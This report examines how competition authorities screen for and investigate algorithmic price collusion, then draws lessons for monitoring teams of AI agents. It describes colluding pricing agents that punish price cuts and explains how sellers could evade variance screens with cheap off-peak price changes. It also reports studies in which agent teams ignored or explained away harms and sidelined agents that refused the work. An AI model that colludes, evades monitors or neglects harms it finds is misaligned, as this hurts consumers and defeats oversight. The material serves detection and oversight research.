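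Unsupervised methods need no labels, because they look for cases that differ from the rest. They could find one unusual local market among hundreds. But if learning agents had raised prices in most of those markets, the competitive ones would be the outliers.

### Variation added on purpose

A cartel that knows how a screen works can try to avoid it. *Algorithms and Competition*, a 2019 joint study by the French and German competition authorities, discussed this. According to the OECD's G7 note, the study found that firms could use algorithms to make prices differ or fluctuate occasionally, for example when demand is low, while colluding the rest of the time.

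Colluding sellers could avoid a variance screen at very little cost. Suppose two sellers charge 1.775 for 22 hours a day and 1.47 for two hours in the middle of the night, when they make 1% of their sales. The coefficient of variation rises from zero to about 5%, but customers still pay 1.772 on average. Weighting each price by the quantity sold would remove most of the added variation, but public price records rarely include quantities. The OECD argues that an effective screen also makes collusion less profitable, because cartels have to distort their prices to avoid it, but the distortion in this example costs the sellers almost nothing.

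The French and German authorities were concerned with people who use software to hide an agreement. A learning agent would have an incentive to evade a screen by varying its prices only if being flagged reduced the profit it learns from. An operator could accidentally create that incentive by screening its own agents and keeping only the versions that passed. Some of those versions might charge lower prices, and others might charge high prices that vary more.

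### What authorities have disclosed

In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said it was "actively screening for algorithmic collusion" with machine learning, AI agents and more traditional tools. It uses the results alongside legal and economic analysis. The statement doesn't describe the tests or the markets, or give the number of markets flagged or of flags that proved correct.

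The CMA has had trouble with screening before. In 2017 it released an app that let public buyers check their own tenders with twelve tests, which the app combined into a suspicion score using weights the CMA had set from theory. Because each buyer ran the app separately, the CMA could not pool the results to improve the weights, and critics questioned whether the app could detect bid rigging at all. The CMA withdrew it in January 2020.

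The European Commission is running a "large-scale exercise" on pricing algorithms. Linsey McCallum, the acting head of its competition department, told a conference in Washington on 25 March 2026 that it had picked up "what look to be some red flags". Crofts (2026), in *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*, also quotes McCallum as mentioning possible "anomalous pricing contact". This may mean that the Commission found contacts between competitors instead of, or as well as, suspicious prices. McCallum gave no numbers and named no markets in the quoted remarks.

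In its *Tender Study on modern pricing and risks of collusion* (2025), the European Commission also sought a contractor to study whether modern pricing and revenue management helped cause the rise in concentration and profit margins over the past 25 years, including by making collusion more likely. The budget is €350,000. Proposals were due in November 2025 and the contract can last 15 months, so the work could run until February 2027 or later. The study could help the Commission choose which markets to screen, but it isn't a screen itself.

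Elsewhere, most specialised screening concerns procurement. Schrepel (2025), in *Computational Antitrust*, reviewed contributions from 25 competition agencies and found that detecting bid rigging was their most common specific use of computational tools. Spain's BRAVA system combines a classifier with maps of the links between firms, bids and people, and shows which features led to each flag. Catalonia trained a neural network on cartel data from Switzerland, Italy and Japan. Procurement is attractive to screen partly because governments often already hold the bids, sometimes including the losing ones.

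A few agencies monitor retail prices, which is closer to what a screen for pricing agents would have to do. Chile tracks more than 80,000 products every day for price anomalies, Colombia collects supermarket prices and air fares, and Pakistan tests regional prices for anomalies and structural breaks. Pakistan's market intelligence unit has identified 162 potential cases, but Schrepel does not report how many involved an offence.

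Schrepel warns that agencies may come to pursue whatever their tools can detect and neglect equally harmful conduct that leaves no clear pattern in the data. Tacit collusion between learning agents could easily be conduct of that kind. The emphasis on procurement also appears to be continuing, since Morrison Foerster reports that the CMA sharpened its focus on bid rigging in the third quarter of 2026.

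The OECD found that competition authorities rarely publish how often they screen, what methods they use or how well those methods work, partly because they fear that cartels would adapt. South Korea is more open than most. In 2006 it launched BRIAS, a screening tool that gave so many tenders high scores that officials struggled to choose which to investigate. They used it more after improvements completed in 2018. Between 2007 and 2021, BRIAS contributed to 16 cases that ended in sanctions, 13 of them in 2018 or later. These figures don't show how many tenders it flagged wrongly or how many cartels it missed.

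### Why the error rates matter

Even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

Suppose an authority screens 10,000 markets, of which 1% are collusive. The screen catches 80% of the collusive markets and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive markets | 80 | 20 | 100 |
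| Other markets | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flagged markets, 80 are collusive, or about 14%. Collusion is about 14 times as common among flagged markets as among all the markets screened, but about six flags in seven are wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of the non-collusive markets.

The result is worse if the screen detects human cartels better than it detects collusion by learning agents. If all 100 collusive markets involved learning agents and the screen caught only 20 of them, about 4% of flags would be correct. The authority might conclude from its investigations that algorithmic collusion was rarer than it was.

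If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, applying it to the 575 flagged markets leaves 64 collusive ones and about 25 others, so 72% of the remaining flags are right. But two tests that use the same prices may make the same mistakes. For example, a market without collusion could fail both a test for parallel prices and a test for sudden breaks because its software reacts quickly to rivals. If the second test flagged half of the 495 non-collusive markets again, only about 21% of the remaining flags would be right. Evidence of a different kind, such as costs or documents, is therefore more useful than another price statistic.

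Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on the authority's powers. An authority that must prove an agreement before it can act would count a flag on a market with tacit collusion as a false alarm. The CMA could find the same flag useful, because it can sometimes use a market investigation to remedy the effects of coordination without establishing whether firms had reached an understanding.

### Screening what companies say in public

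Firms sometimes coordinate in the open, for example by telling investors that the whole industry needs to raise prices. In *Public communication and collusion*, a 2025 discussion paper from the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics, Duso, Harrington and colleagues propose a way to search for such statements. Their method counts pairs of words that refer to a firm's competitors or strategy, such as "competitor should" and "raise price", and gives each firm a quarterly score.

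The European Commission has already run a search of this kind. According to Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, it used automated text analysis on more than 350,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. Almost 15,000 companies held the calls between 2004 and 2022. The Commission said it had found no systemic problem, but the search led to at least one investigation.

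*Collusive Content in Corporate Communications* (Azevedo, Harrington and Rusu, 2026) uses a language model instead of a list of word pairs, and reports error figures. The model screened 498,602 transcripts, which would take 43 years to listen to, and flagged 0.12% of them. A human expert reviewed the 301 highest-scoring transcripts and disagreed with the model on 64% of them.

The model wrongly flagged roughly 193 of those 301 transcripts, or about 1 in 2,600 of all the transcripts it read. This illustrates the base-rate problem: collusive statements are so rare that even a small error rate produced more wrong flags than right ones. The model still narrowed half a million transcripts to 301, few enough for a person to read. The audit covered only the highest scores, so it could not show how many collusive statements the model had missed.

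A flag counts as correct here if the expert also found language that could help competitors coordinate. A correct flag is not proof that anyone broke the law or that prices rose. In a case study of Brazilian airlines, Azevedo and colleagues followed up the flagged statements and found convincing evidence that two airlines had used public remarks to coordinate capacity cuts.

If two learning agents arrive at high prices by trial and error, a search of earnings calls would find no evidence of it. It might be more productive to have a language model search the websites of pricing-software vendors for rules meant to raise prices, like the one Musolff found.

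## What investigators find with documents, data and code

A flag from a screen, a complaint or a newspaper report points an authority to a market but shows little of what is happening in it. The authority can keep watching from outside, or use its legal powers to obtain documents, data and software. The OECD's 2023 note on algorithmic competition lists techniques for both, many taken from research on online platforms. Most suit an investigation of one firm's program. They are harder to use on pricing agents, because what one agent does depends on what the others do.

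### Testing from outside

The simplest technique is scraping, in which a program visits web pages and records the prices it finds. The program stops working when a site changes its layout, and the gaps between visits limit what it can show about how sellers react to each other. Chen, Mislove and Wilson's program visited Amazon every 25 minutes. At that interval, if one seller cuts its price and a rival responds two minutes later, both new prices appear at the next visit, and the investigator can't tell who moved first.

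An API, which lets one program request data from another, is more dependable and might supply the exact time of each change. Public APIs often leave out data an investigator needs. An authority with the right powers can make a platform provide a special one, although the platform's engineers would have to build it.

Investigators can also check what individual customers see, using either programs that pose as customers with different profiles (a sock-puppet audit) or real customers who record the prices they see (a mystery-shopper audit). They may need one of these audits before studying collusion, since scraped prices are of little use if most buyers get a different offer. Authorities can also survey customers, but people misremember, and they rarely know why a price was high.

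None of these techniques lets an investigator change a rival's price. An investigator posing as a customer can vary the customer's location or browsing history, but an agent that punishes price cuts reacts to other sellers' prices. To provoke such an agent, the authority would have to pose as a seller and offer the same product for less, much as Bramante did with a custom-built repricer. The OECD doesn't list this technique. It would interfere with the market under investigation, and it would show only how the agents treat a newcomer, which may differ from how they treat each other.

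### Reading the code and running it

Once an authority opens a formal case, it can usually raid offices, demand information and interview the engineers. The OECD describes an investigation that starts with the program's role in the business: what the firm wanted it to do, who built it, what data it uses and what risks the developers noted in their test reports.

An investigator could read the software's objective in the code. This could answer questions that researchers studying real markets had to leave open, such as whether a German petrol station's software maximised the profit of that station or of its whole chain. If the objective included a competitor's profit, the firm would find that very hard to explain.

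Static analysis, which means reading code without running it, works best for finding explicit instructions, such as a list of sellers that the program must never undercut. It doesn't show how the program interacts with its surroundings or what a learning agent learned in training. The code may also be hard to read because it is complicated or deliberately obscure.

Dynamic testing means running the program. The investigator can watch it handle its ordinary inputs, which shows what it does but not why. The investigator can also choose inputs to test a particular suspicion, which is more powerful, but no one can try every input. If a program's inputs are its own last price, the last prices of five rivals and the hour of the day, and each price can take 100 values, there are 24 trillion possible combinations. Testing a thousand per second would take about 760 years. The OECD warns that a test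 reveals little about untested inputs, even ones that differ only slightly.

An investigator testing one firm's pricing program would concentrate on the situations that matter most, such as a rival's price cut. To see what happens after the program's first response, the investigator also needs the rival's program and a demand model to supply both programs with sales figures. Because the firms are competitors and their software is a trade secret, the authority would have to run both programs itself. If either program is still learning, the authority should test a copy, because the original would otherwise learn from the test prices.

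Explainable AI, a field that develops ways to interpret complex models, offers some shortcuts, but most of them describe one program at a time. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a program's average output changes as one input changes. Suppose an agent responds to a rival's price of 1.60 by charging 1.50 if its own last price was high and 1.775 if it was already low, roughly as it would if it punished once and then forgave. When both cases are equally common, the plot hides the punishment by showing an average response of about 1.64, which the agent never gives.

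The firm's own past experiments may be more useful. Large digital companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of something to randomly chosen customers, and an authority can ask for the results. Price tests from the relevant period might record how rivals responded to an actual price cut.

This work requires specialists. In 2022, 19 of the 32 competition authorities in a survey cited by the OECD had a data unit, up from 11 of 35 at the end of 2019. Data scientists made up 6% of the non-administrative competition staff at the UK's CMA and 1% at France's competition authority.

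### Two cases about single algorithms

Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, advertised on Australian television that it would help people find the ideal hotel for the best price. For each hotel, it showed one booking site's offer in large green type. Australia's competition and consumer authority suspected that this offer was often not the cheapest and used its compulsory powers to get the source code and the data going into and out of the algorithm. Its data scientists read the code line by line.

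According to the OECD, each side then hired an expert to determine which inputs influenced the algorithm most. The experts used different methods and reached different conclusions, but they agreed on a simple count showing that the prominent offer was not the cheapest available in about 66% of listings. In January 2020 the court found that Trivago had misled consumers. An appeal failed, and the company was ordered to pay a penalty of 44.7 million Australian dollars.

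The count was enough because the case concerned a promise about the algorithm's output, and each listing's data included the price needed to check that promise. Nobody had to establish how the algorithm worked. A collusion case has no such benchmark in the data, because the competitive price may be one that nobody charged. An investigator could still use simple counts to help show how often a seller matched a rival's price cut within an hour, or how often competing firms accepted the prices that a shared program recommended.

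Italy's competition authority investigated how Amazon chooses which offer appears in its Buy Box. It found that the algorithm favoured sellers that used Amazon's own logistics service, which put rival logistics companies at a disadvantage. In its 2025 note for the G7, the OECD reports that the authority had no access to Amazon's internal systems and data, and could only observe how the algorithm responded to controlled "laboratory" inputs. Such tests may miss how the algorithm works overall, or how it will behave after it has learned more.

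The OECD's earlier note, by contrast, lists the Italian case among those in which an authority had access to the algorithm and data, and describes a score that seems to be a linear function of five variables. The authority may have obtained a description of the score without being able to examine the running system, but neither note explains the difference.

An investigator can learn a lot about a formula that simple by testing it with controlled inputs. A linear function of five variables has six unknown numbers, so an investigator who could see the score could recover it with six well-chosen tests. If the investigator could see only which offer won, the task would take more tests but still be manageable. But a pricing agent that remembers past prices and keeps learning has no short formula to recover.

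### Harm without a responsible program

The OECD points out that an authority may see the overall harm from algorithmic collusion, such as a general rise in prices, without being able to tell which algorithms caused it. This is most likely when every firm's program reacts to its competitors' prices.

In the smaller German petrol markets that Assad and colleagues studied, margins rose only where every station had adopted pricing software. An investigator who tested one station's program against a rival that priced by hand might therefore find nothing wrong with it. Investigators also can't divide the blame by asking whether prices would fall without a given program. If removing either of two programs would end the increase, each is responsible for all of it by that test.

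The OECD considers current methods for explaining algorithms' decisions better suited to examining one firm's conduct than to detecting collusion, though it notes that some authorities think they can already detect collusion this way. It also suggests that authorities identify markets where several firms buy pricing software from the same outside company. Nearly all the pricing cases so far have involved either such a supplier or an agreement between people.

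### What exposed the pricing cases

In the poster cartel case, which the CMA decided in 2016, two companies had agreed not to undercut each other on certain posters and frames sold on Amazon's UK site, and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. One of them, GB eye, reported the arrangement to the CMA and avoided a fine. In a related American case, the sellers wrote code that made the software set the agreed prices. The software made the cartel easier to run, but investigators did not have to work out what it had learned, because the offence was the agreement between the sellers.

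The OECD describes a similar British case, in which two energy suppliers agreed not to target each other's customers. Here too, people made the decision and used software to carry it out, in this case a shared algorithm that blocked each supplier from approaching the other's customers.

Cases involving shared software are harder to judge because the firms may never have spoken to each other. The French and German authorities distinguish two ways such software can align competitors. At the level of code, competitors may use the same pricing method or even delegate their pricing decisions to the same company. At the level of data, the software may pass information between them or learn from data they all supply. In either case, what the firms knew matters legally.

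The EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian case about Eturas, a shared travel-booking system that capped discounts. It held that firms which knew of the cap could be presumed to have taken part unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it or offered other evidence, such as proof that they regularly gave larger discounts. An investigator in such a case therefore needs records of which firms received and read which messages.

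#### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Eichlin, Plötz and colleagues (2026) report in *Pricing tools in the crosshairs*, an article from the law firm Linklaters, that competing landlords gave RealPage non-public information, including the rents in signed leases, lease terms and future occupancy. The software used this information to recommend rents to all of them. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2022 on how RealPage was helping landlords decide rents. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued, alleging a conspiracy among competitors with RealPage at its centre. The department also pointed to features that monitored whether landlords followed the recommendations and encouraged them to do so.

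Investigators can use contracts, databases and technical documentation to establish a data flow like this. They can show that rivals pooled confidential information without explaining how the program turns the data into a rent or estimating what rents would have been under competition. They still have to show that the landlords' conduct amounted to an agreement.

RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement bars the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. The software may no longer use competitors' non-public data when generating a rent. RealPage may not train its models on leases that are still in effect, but it can apparently still use leases that have ended. It must also remove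 or redesign features that restrict rent decreases, and a court-appointed monitor will check compliance.

These terms let the monitor trace which data the models use in training and which they use to set rents. The terms would not stop two learning agents from coordinating through public prices alone, as the agents in the standard market do.

The court approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), although MLex's summary calls the approval preliminary. A later settlement document from the US Department of Justice describes the RealPage judgment as entered. The US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Greystar is dated 2 March, and a judgment for another landlord, LivCor, followed by 1 July. Morrison Foerster reports that the Department reached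 a proposed settlement with one more large landlord in the third quarter, and that a court let a group of state attorneys general continue their case against RealPage and three landlords.

#### Hotels in Atlantic City and the UK

Hotel guests sued casino hotels in Atlantic City that used the same pricing platform. A lower court dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the appeals court found it sufficient to allege that the hotels gave the platform current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and then followed a very high proportion of the platform's recommendations.

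That last allegation is a count of the kind that proved useful in the Trivago case, and investigators should be able to confirm or refute it from the platform's logs. The ruling established only that the case could proceed. Daniel Glad, the Justice Department official, stressed that in a criminal case the government would have to prove an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt. He advised companies to know what data goes into their pricing tools, where the outputs go, and whether the tools pool competitors' non-public information.

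In its hotel investigation, the CMA suspects that Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared competitively sensitive information through STR, a data analytics tool owned by CoStar. It is investigating all four companies. The investigation opened on 24 February 2026 and was announced on 2 March (*Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services*, 2026). As of June, the CMA planned to gather information until August and had not decided whether it had enough evidence to issue formal objections. The suspected offence is sharing information, so the CMA could prove it without showing that any program set prices, let alone learned to coordinate them.

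### No confirmed case of autonomous learning

In its 2025 note, which covers public information up to July of that year, the OECD described collusion through autonomous learning as a hypothetical risk and found no cases on it in the G7 countries. The main cases since then have not changed this, because RealPage and both hotel cases depend on information that competitors supplied to a common company. In March 2026, Eichlin and colleagues still described precedent on algorithmic collusion as rare.

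The absence of cases is weak evidence that such collusion is rare, because an authority that must prove an agreement has little reason to spend years investigating a market where it expects to find no agreement. Businesses and other interested parties told Japan's competition authority that parallel conduct arising from pricing algorithms was "somewhat unrealistic", because firms differ in their data, culture and learning processes. Rematching experiments on simulated agents give this argument some support.

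According to the law firm Paul Weiss, European Commission officials have confirmed that several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing are under way. The officials have not disclosed whether any of these concern learning agents.

### What the law asks investigators to prove

The evidence an authority needs depends on the legal power it uses. The CMA distinguishes four kinds of algorithmic collusion: a tool that carries out an agreement, a common intermediary, programs that react predictably to each other, and systems that learn to coordinate by themselves. It could find collusion through predictable reactions hard to prosecute, because illegal collusion requires a common understanding between businesses. The law firm Paul Weiss explains that the CMA could instead open a market investigation, which does not require a common understanding. The Digital Markets, Competition and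 Consumers Act 2024 also gives the CMA the power to test algorithms directly.

Even if the CMA did not have to prove an agreement, it would still have to find out how the programs were keeping prices high, because the right remedy depends on how they do it. For example, ordering firms to change their prices at different times should work on the memoryless agents that Conjeaud and colleagues studied, but not on agents that see their rivals' current prices. The same order could therefore work in one market and fail in another that looked the same from outside.

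Under Japanese law, if one company supplies most of the pricing software in a market and sets its customers' prices without their knowledge, the competition authority may treat that company as a monopolist. Investigators would have to prove the supplier's market share and its control over prices, but not that its customers had any understanding with each other.

#### The European Commission's 2026 guidelines

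On 3 September 2026 the European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines on Article 102, the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position. Under these, two or more independent firms can be dominant together, and tacit coordination can be enough to make them so, even without an agreement or corporate link. The Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 in this way, but adds in a footnote that the growing use of algorithms "may lead to more findings of collective dominance based on tacit coordination".

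The Commission gives particular attention to algorithms supplied by platforms or other third parties. It thinks these algorithms may help firms coordinate despite differences between them that normally make coordination harder. It also thinks AI may let firms observe each other in markets that would otherwise be less transparent.

To establish collective dominance of this kind, the Commission looks at whether the firms can reach terms of coordination, whether each can tell if the others keep to them, and whether a credible deterrent exists. Under earlier case law, it also matters whether outside competitors or customers could undo the coordination. A deterrent may exist when each firm knows that a competitive move would provoke similar moves by the others and bring it no benefit.

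This would bring the dispute about punishment into a legal case. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results could help either side, because one-period price cuts were rarely profitable but longer plans to exploit a rival usually were. The firms' lawyers would presumably emphasise the longer plans. They could also argue that managers like Harrington's booksellers did not know how their software worked and so were unaware of any likely reaction.

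Even if the Commission proved collective dominance, high prices alone would not break the rules in these guidelines, because dominance is legal and the guidelines cover only conduct that excludes competitors. The European Commission's press release, *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026), lists predatory pricing, exclusive agreements and refusals to supply among its examples. The guidelines could matter if two sellers' agents learned to cut their prices together whenever a newcomer appeared. If the agents charged 1.775 and did nothing to exclude other sellers, the Commission would have to argue that the price itself was abusive, and the OECD describes such cases as extremely rare.

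### A ban on certain pricing rules

In the 2018 paper that introduced the two booksellers, Harrington proposed the more direct approach of making certain pricing rules illegal, whether or not anyone had agreed to use them. An authority would prove a violation by reading the program, or by feeding it data and observing the prices it returned. A firm could run the same test on its own agent before using it.

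Someone would first have to decide which pricing rules to prohibit, and Harrington set out three steps for doing so. Researchers would simulate markets where learning agents sometimes reach high prices and sometimes competitive ones. They would then look for properties that the agents' pricing rules had when prices were high and lacked when they were competitive. Finally, they would ban rules with those properties and rerun the simulations, to see whether high prices became less common and whether the ban also removed rules that made the market more efficient.

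The second step is difficult because punishment can look like competition. A seller that cares only about current profit also lowers its price when its rival does. This table compares such a seller, which expects its rival to repeat its last price, with an agent that holds the price at 1.775 and punishes cuts in the way Calvano and colleagues described. Both are in the standard market.

| Rival's last price | Reply of a seller maximising current profit | Reply of a punishing agent |
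|---|---|---|
| 1.775 | 1.60 | 1.775 |
| 1.60 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 1.54 |

An investigator who tested only how sellers respond to a price cut to 1.60 would see almost the same response from the punishing agent and the other seller. The two differ most when nobody has cut the price, because the punishing agent leaves it at 1.775 and the other seller undercuts. A ban based on this difference would in effect require sellers to undercut when doing so raises their short-run profit. This requirement is close to Hartline and colleagues' limit on calibrated regret.

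A ban on punishment would also miss agents that keep prices high without punishing anyone, such as Frick's fastest learners. A law could instead target the bottlenecks in strategy graphs, but these can remain after prices fall.

Harrington's third step should catch some of these problems, because the simulations would show whether agents found another way to keep prices high once the first was blocked. But the simulations would cover only the learning methods and markets that researchers chose. A firm might use a different method, or retrain its agent until it passed the authority's test.

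The ban could also be too broad. Price matching is an obvious rule to prohibit because it sustained high prices so well in Hillenbrand and colleagues' laboratory market. But a shop may match a competitor's lower price simply to keep its customers, and its program would contain the same rule.

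## What this suggests for monitoring other groups of AI agents

Companies also use groups of AI agents to write software, manage bookings and draft business proposals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways such groups can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination). Agents with different goals may miss an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none (conflict). Agents that are meant to compete may cooperate instead (collusion).

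High prices are the standard example of collusion, but most operators of agent teams want their agents to cooperate. The pricing evidence therefore helps mostly with how to monitor a group, and much less with what to look for. Hammond and colleagues warned that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. Researchers have since compared teams of language-model agents with single agents, and these comparisons provide at least a partial check on four inferences from the pricing evidence.

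### A bad outcome may be visible when its cause is not

Very different pricing agents can arrive at the same high price. This problem should arise in any group whose separate choices combine into one result, because many combinations can produce the same result.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides good evidence of this in settings other than pricing. It compares a single agent serving everyone with a team that has one agent per user, across 77 scenarios in which several users draw on one shared resource. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens (the units of text that providers use to meter language models) that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers' changes competed for testing time before a software release. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full.

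The table shows results for two Anthropic models when the agents in a team could message each other. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible plan. The last row shows how often an urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
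|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Testing time | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The teams did worse in all three environments, but for different reasons, which can't be learned from the success rates. With the token budget, many agents never did anything. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls. When such a patient missed the deadline, at least one Opus 5 agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, so the main problem was a failure to act on them. With Sonnet 5 the figure was only 47%, so agents often never put the facts together.

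In a fourth environment, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one user had made a special request. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in 94–99% of the completed team runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47–67%. Even with a message log, a monitor who checked only whether the request was sent would often conclude, wrongly, that the agent had ignored it.

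An operator with complete records has more evidence than an outsider who sees only prices, but may still fail to find the cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much complete records help, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts marked which component was responsible for each failure and the step at which it became inevitable. An automated investigator with the full record identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the investigator rerun the system from a suspect step raised its accuracy on steps only to 33.3%.

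Complete records therefore help a lot but often leave the cause uncertain. The experts also sometimes disagreed at first, especially about which step caused the failure. Chen and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. However, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still finds that every method it tests is markedly worse at identifying the step than the agent.

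### Checking agents one at a time can miss what the group does

Pricing agents mostly stopped coordinating when they were matched with new partners, which suggests that the high prices depended on which agents were paired. If so, a monitor that tests each agent separately could miss the coordination.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in teams that draft consulting proposals and write software. On a seven-point ethics scale, proposals from a single agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than proposals from a team of agents built on the same model. Some single agents refused the work, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Some agents in teams refused too, but the others stopped emailing them and finished the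 proposal without them. Knowing that several agents were willing to refuse would therefore have been little help in predicting what the team would produce.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, for a total of $108,000, but the budget was $100,000. The program could not meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In a second task, they wrote a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation.

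Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. This table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score fell below the single agent's. In the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

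| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. An operator could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

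Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they saw that it missed patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not these behaviours. In the recommender task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, leaving most of it unexplained.

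Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Appointing a safety lead, one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average but the recommender score by only 1.5. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

A sceptic could reply that all of this can also be found in individual agents, since keeping to an assigned task is an individual habit, and often a sensible one. A better individual test might give an agent one small part of a flawed program and check whether it reports the flaw. Hartline and colleagues' pricing audit offers some support for this view, because it can detect high prices by examining each seller separately.

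That reply doesn't work for an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, depending on how many agents requested a resource called A. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in one condition and different in the other. Both conditions used the same set of prompts, distributed differently among the groups. With one model, agents requested A 160 times out of 216 when their group shared a number and 158 times when it did not. Yet no group completed all eight jobs in the first condition, while nine groups did in the second. Because the agents received the same prompts and made nearly the same number of requests, checking them individually would have shown almost no difference between the conditions.

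Groups can therefore produce results that individual tests don't predict. Whether a group can develop goals that none of its members has is a separate question. Hammond and colleagues say that discussion of it is necessarily speculative, and they knew of no example among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk.

### Changing the partner or the situation reveals more than watching

Researchers learned more about pricing agents by forcing price changes and swapping their partners than by watching the prices they settled on. The idea of swapping partners predates its use on frozen pricing agents.

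Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure called joint policy correlation. They trained the same pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance events in training. Then they paired agents from different runs and calculated

loss = (average score with own partner − average score with other partners) / average score with own partner

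In a simple game of laser tag, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 on average, while pairs combined from different training runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map, where agents could see less of the game, the loss was 71.7%. Agents had learned habits that worked only with their own partner, even though every run used the same method and the same game. The loss was only 0.3% in an apple-collecting game and 2.2% in a route-finding game, presumably because those games required little coordination.

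Lanctot and colleagues also reduced the problem by training agents against a mixture of partners, which lowered the loss to 5.5% on the smaller map and 15% on the larger one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso connect this work to the collapse they found when they rematched frozen pricing agents.

Later researchers have asked whether changing only the seed is a strong enough test. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) also pairs agents whose designs differ, for example in the type of neural network. Such pairings are closer to what happens when separate companies' agents meet, but most rematching tests on pricing agents haven't included them.

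Other evidence suggests that the laser tag result may not generalise. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained five sets of driving agents independently and found that they did about as well with agents from other sets as with their own partners. Language models may also be less tied to particular partners, because they don't learn a task from scratch with one partner. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), a stronger and a weaker model played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. Mixed teams scored between the two models' usual results, without the sharp drop that older learning agents show. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and tried only one pair of models.

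A language model's results still depend on its partners. In *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini played Werewolf, a game in which a secret minority tries to deceive everyone else. As the werewolves, it won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against itself. The gap probably reflects the strength of its opponents more than learned conventions. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) similarly finds that scores depend on both the partner and the layout of the task. A monitor that swaps partners should therefore compare several swaps before concluding that two agents had a special arrangement.

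Changing the situation can be more informative. Paliskara and colleagues suspected that their personal assistants failed because agents placed orders before reading their messages, so they reran team episodes that had failed. These are the results for Opus 5:

| Change made before the rerun | Failed runs that now honoured the request |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% |
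| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% |

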